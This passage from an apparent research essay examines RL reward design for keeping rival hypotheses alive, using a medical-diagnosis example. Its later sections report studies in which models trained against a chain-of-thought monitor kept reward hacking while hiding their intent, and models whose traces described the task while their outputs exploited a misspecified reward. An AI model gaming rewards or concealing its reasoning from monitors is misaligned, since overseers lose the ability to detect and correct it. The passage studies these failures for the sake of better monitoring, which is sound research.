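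Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes that incentive. This works well for rival methods, because when two methods both reach the right answer, the rarer one earns more and becomes more common. It protects rival diagnoses less. Over many patients, "appendicitis" would still earn an average of 0.57 (0.5 × 1.14) and "kidney stone" 0.39 (0.3 × 1.29). Even if only one trace in 16 named "kidney stone", that answer would average just 0.45. A bonus of this size would slow the loss of the "kidney stone" diagnosis but not prevent it.

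A developer can also penalise the trained model for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

which changes if P and Q trade places. RLVR normally uses D(π‖B), where π is the trained model and B the base model. Reversing the order gives a penalty that protects coverage. In the table, the base model names each condition with its true probability, and training shrinks everything except appendicitis in proportion.

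| Probability left for all other answers | D(π‖B) | D(B‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 0.0005 | 0.69 | 3.11 |

The usual penalty hardly changes as the trained model stops giving the stone as an answer, because it weights each answer by how often the trained model gives it. In this example, it can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693. The reversed penalty weights each answer by how often the base model gave it, and it grows without limit as the stone disappears from the trained model's answers.

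Many developers use little or no penalty of either kind, and Damani and colleagues used none. When Zhou applied a penalty on problems the base model rarely solved, the losses on those problems disappeared.

The reversed penalty has its own drawback, because it preserves the base model's mistakes along with its useful rival hypotheses. It might also make traces harder to monitor, since Xiong and colleagues found that versions of a model with less varied output were usually easier to monitor. Like the bonus, it would keep the stone in three traces out of ten without adding it to the other seven.

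### Rewarding the resolution of uncertainty

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward a model for becoming more certain as it reasons. They noticed that in correct traces, the entropy of the next token tended to fall more often and more steeply than in wrong ones. Their score adds up these falls:

ERR = Σ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0) / ln(T + 1)

Hₜ is the entropy at token t and T is the length of the trace. Only correct answers receive the bonus, which is 0.3 times this score, up to a limit of 0.5. High entropy is not penalised, so the model can open a question and be rewarded for settling it. A second phase of training drops the bonus and instead favours correct responses that are shorter than others to the same question.

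Jiang and colleagues compared ERR+ with PEAR, which penalizes uncertainty and so lowers the average entropy of the trace. Their results show why this distinction could matter. PEAR cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 36.7%, while ERR+ raised it to 60.0%. On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ERR+ averaged 68.4% over five sets of questions, compared with 64.2% for GRPO, and used a quarter fewer tokens. The 68.4% comes from the best of four runs, and the average run scored 66.1%.

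The order of the phases also mattered. When the researchers applied both rewards from the start, accuracy was only 62.6%. They argue that early pressure to be brief removes uncertain, exploratory text before the model has learned to use it. The result supports letting a model explore before training it to be concise.

But entropy can fall without any new information about the patient. When the model is about to name one of the patient's possible conditions, the entropy of its choice is about 1.14. Once the sampler has drawn "kidney", the next token is almost certainly "stone", so the entropy drops nearly to zero. That drop is rewarded as much as one that follows a urine test.

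Jiang and colleagues checked whether their model was creating uncertainty just to resolve it, but the check is weak. The ratio of total rises in entropy to total falls stayed near 1, as it would for any trace that starts and ends at a similar entropy. Reversals per trace on GSM8K fell from 1,013 with GRPO to 610 with ERR+, but the traces shrank by about the same proportion, from 2,281 tokens to 1,324.

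The improvement in accuracy may be real, but the published settings give another reason to doubt the explanation for it. After the first phase, the falls in a typical GSM8K trace of about 1,600 tokens added up to roughly 281. Dividing by ln(1,613) (about 7.4) and multiplying by 0.3 gives a bonus of about 11, far above the limit of 0.5. If the researchers applied the formula as written, nearly every correct trace would have earned the same maximum bonus, and the reward couldn't have favoured traces that resolved more uncertainty.

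### Rivals that never mattered

The main objection to rewarding alternatives is that a model can name them without considering them. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 to the reward for any trace that mentions three diagnoses. The model can most easily earn it by adding a sentence such as "A kidney stone or a hernia is also possible, but appendicitis fits better" to every trace. The sentence takes about twenty tokens and leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Rewarding parallel blocks similarly taught Parallel-R1 to branch where branching didn't help.

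Multi-Answer RL is less vulnerable because it rewards a rival only when it is correct. The model earns nothing for listing a hernia when no patient has one. Over many patients, the model therefore learns which rivals are worth listing and how much confidence to place in each.

This reward doesn't teach the model to weigh alternatives in its trace. Apart from format, Puri and colleagues score only the answers and their confidences. A model could spend its whole trace on appendicitis, then add the two other conditions most often seen with those symptoms, using their usual frequencies as confidences. That response would score well even though the model never compared the three diagnoses.

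A developer who wants the comparison itself might decide to score the trace too. Experience with rewards of that kind has been discouraging.

### What happens when rewards reach the trace

OpenAI argues that rewarding only the answer doesn't push a model to hide its reasoning, and that it selects for traces that help the model succeed. The company says it aims to avoid strongly optimising the traces directly.

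Its caution goes back to experiments in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers based part of the reward on a monitor that read the trace, to discourage models from gaming their tasks. A little of this training made models more capable and better behaved. With too much, the models kept gaming the tasks but stopped revealing their intent in the trace.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar result from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly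 constant.

These percentages imply that most of the extra hacking was silent. If the 26% applies to the hacks themselves, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Pressure on the trace changed what the model wrote far more than it discouraged hacking.

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't guarantee an honest trace either. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) scored only the outputs, but their reward contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured going over it. In another, the model was supposed to compare two equally good responses fairly, but the reward favoured whichever came from Gemini. In the third, the model was supposed to write correct programs, but the reward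 favoured programs that failed some tests.

Three open models learned to follow the reward in 87% of their outputs on average. Their traces mostly kept discussing the task as the prompt described it. In the word-limit task, a model could plan in its trace to stay within the limit and then write three times as much. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward.

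The same thing could happen with alternatives. If a prompt tells a model to consider several diagnoses, but the reward favours answering "appendicitis" every time, the trace may discuss each diagnosis while the answer is still "appendicitis". So even a developer who never scores the trace has to make sure that the reward for the answer makes it useful to consider rivals.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy was to tell the model what the reward favoured. A second model inferred this from sample outputs and their scores, and the researchers put its description in the prompt for half of the training attempts. They then trained the model to produce the resulting traces without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms, especially when models had learned to judge the two responses fairly. The rate of hacking fell only slightly, from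 87% to 79%.

Some rewards on traces do less harm than others. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a way to predict which, based on whether the reward for the trace and the reward for the answer are aligned, unrelated or in conflict. Conflict is the dangerous case. If training rewards the model for adopting the patient's own guess but penalises traces that mention it, the model scores highest by using the guess without mentioning it. Rewarding a comparison of diagnoses would be safer if the comparison led to better answers. On questions where it didn't help, the model would have an incentive to write a comparison and ignore it.

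### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues (2026) reply that a developer can train on traces safely by rewarding the right property. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, they propose two methods. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its trace reaches the right verdict, which requires labelled examples of the behaviour in question. The other needs no labels and rewards mutual information between the trace and the output. This is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

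I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

The researchers report that this second reward prevented models from hiding their reasoning, even when training also penalised them for what a monitor found. It also reduced reward hacking when the task's own reward was faulty.

Rewarding mutual information between the trace and the answer favours traces that commit before the answer. If the model outputs a single diagnosis drawn with the patient's probabilities, the entropy of its output is 1.14. The mutual information is 0 when every trace ends undecided and the diagnosis is chosen only in the final draw, because reading the trace doesn't help to predict the answer. It reaches its maximum, 1.14, when each trace settles on one diagnosis. A model that always answers "appendicitis" also gets no reward, because there is no uncertainty for the trace to reduce.

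Having the model output a list of answers would remove most of this conflict with keeping alternatives open. If the output is "appendicitis 0.5, kidney stone 0.3, third cause 0.15", a trace can fully explain the list while leaving the diagnosis open. A natural way to test this would be to combine Multi-Answer RL with a mutual-information reward.

Even then, an informative trace might not explain much. The sentence "I will answer appendicitis" predicts the answer perfectly but leaves out the reason. Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. They identify two ways a monitor can still fail. It may be unable to extract the information in the trace, for example because the wording is obscure, or it may draw the wrong conclusion from what it extracts.

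### What a reward for open alternatives would have to check

To avoid rewarding empty mentions, the reward would have to depend on how the model uses a rival hypothesis. Part of the reward could come from checking the model's probabilities against outcomes. If the model gives a 0.3 probability of a stone for patients like this one, about three in ten should turn out to have one, and a proper scoring rule rewards the model for getting this probability right.

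Resampling from the middle of the trace could show whether the model might still choose the rival. But a reward for matching the stated probabilities would be easy to exploit. The model could assign three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, then pick its final answer at random in those proportions. Every rival would look open, but accuracy would fall from 0.50 to about 0.36 because the model would often pick a diagnosis it considered less likely. The check would also take a lot of compute, since 16 traces per question with 16 continuations each would add 256 continuations per question.

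A developer could make it harder for a model to fake considering alternatives by training it on pairs of cases that differ only in the urine test. With the figures used earlier, the probability of a stone should be 0.63 if the test finds blood and 0.10 if it doesn't. A model that mentions the stone only as a formality will give it about 0.3 in both cases. The Multi-Answer reward already penalises this, but only by about 0.02 per patient, because blood isn't always informative enough to change the outcome and the formula averages the penalty over three answers. Scoring the change between the paired cases directly would reward the model much more strongly for using the test.

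Hase and Potts (2026), whose method Yan and Hewitt summarise, have tried something close to this. They alter the input and train the model on traces from which a monitor can predict how the model's output will change. Yan and Hewitt object that such methods require developers to know in advance what might go wrong. This seriously limits their use for detecting unknown misconduct, but it matters less for diagnosis, where doctors often know which findings distinguish the candidate diagnoses.

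Paired cases would also reward the model for dropping a rival at the right time. A model that still gives the stone a probability of 0.3 after a clean urine test would lose reward, just as it would for ignoring blood in the urine. The developer could base all of these rewards on the answers and confidences, without scoring the trace. The model would then have a reason to compare the diagnoses, but not necessarily to write the comparison down.
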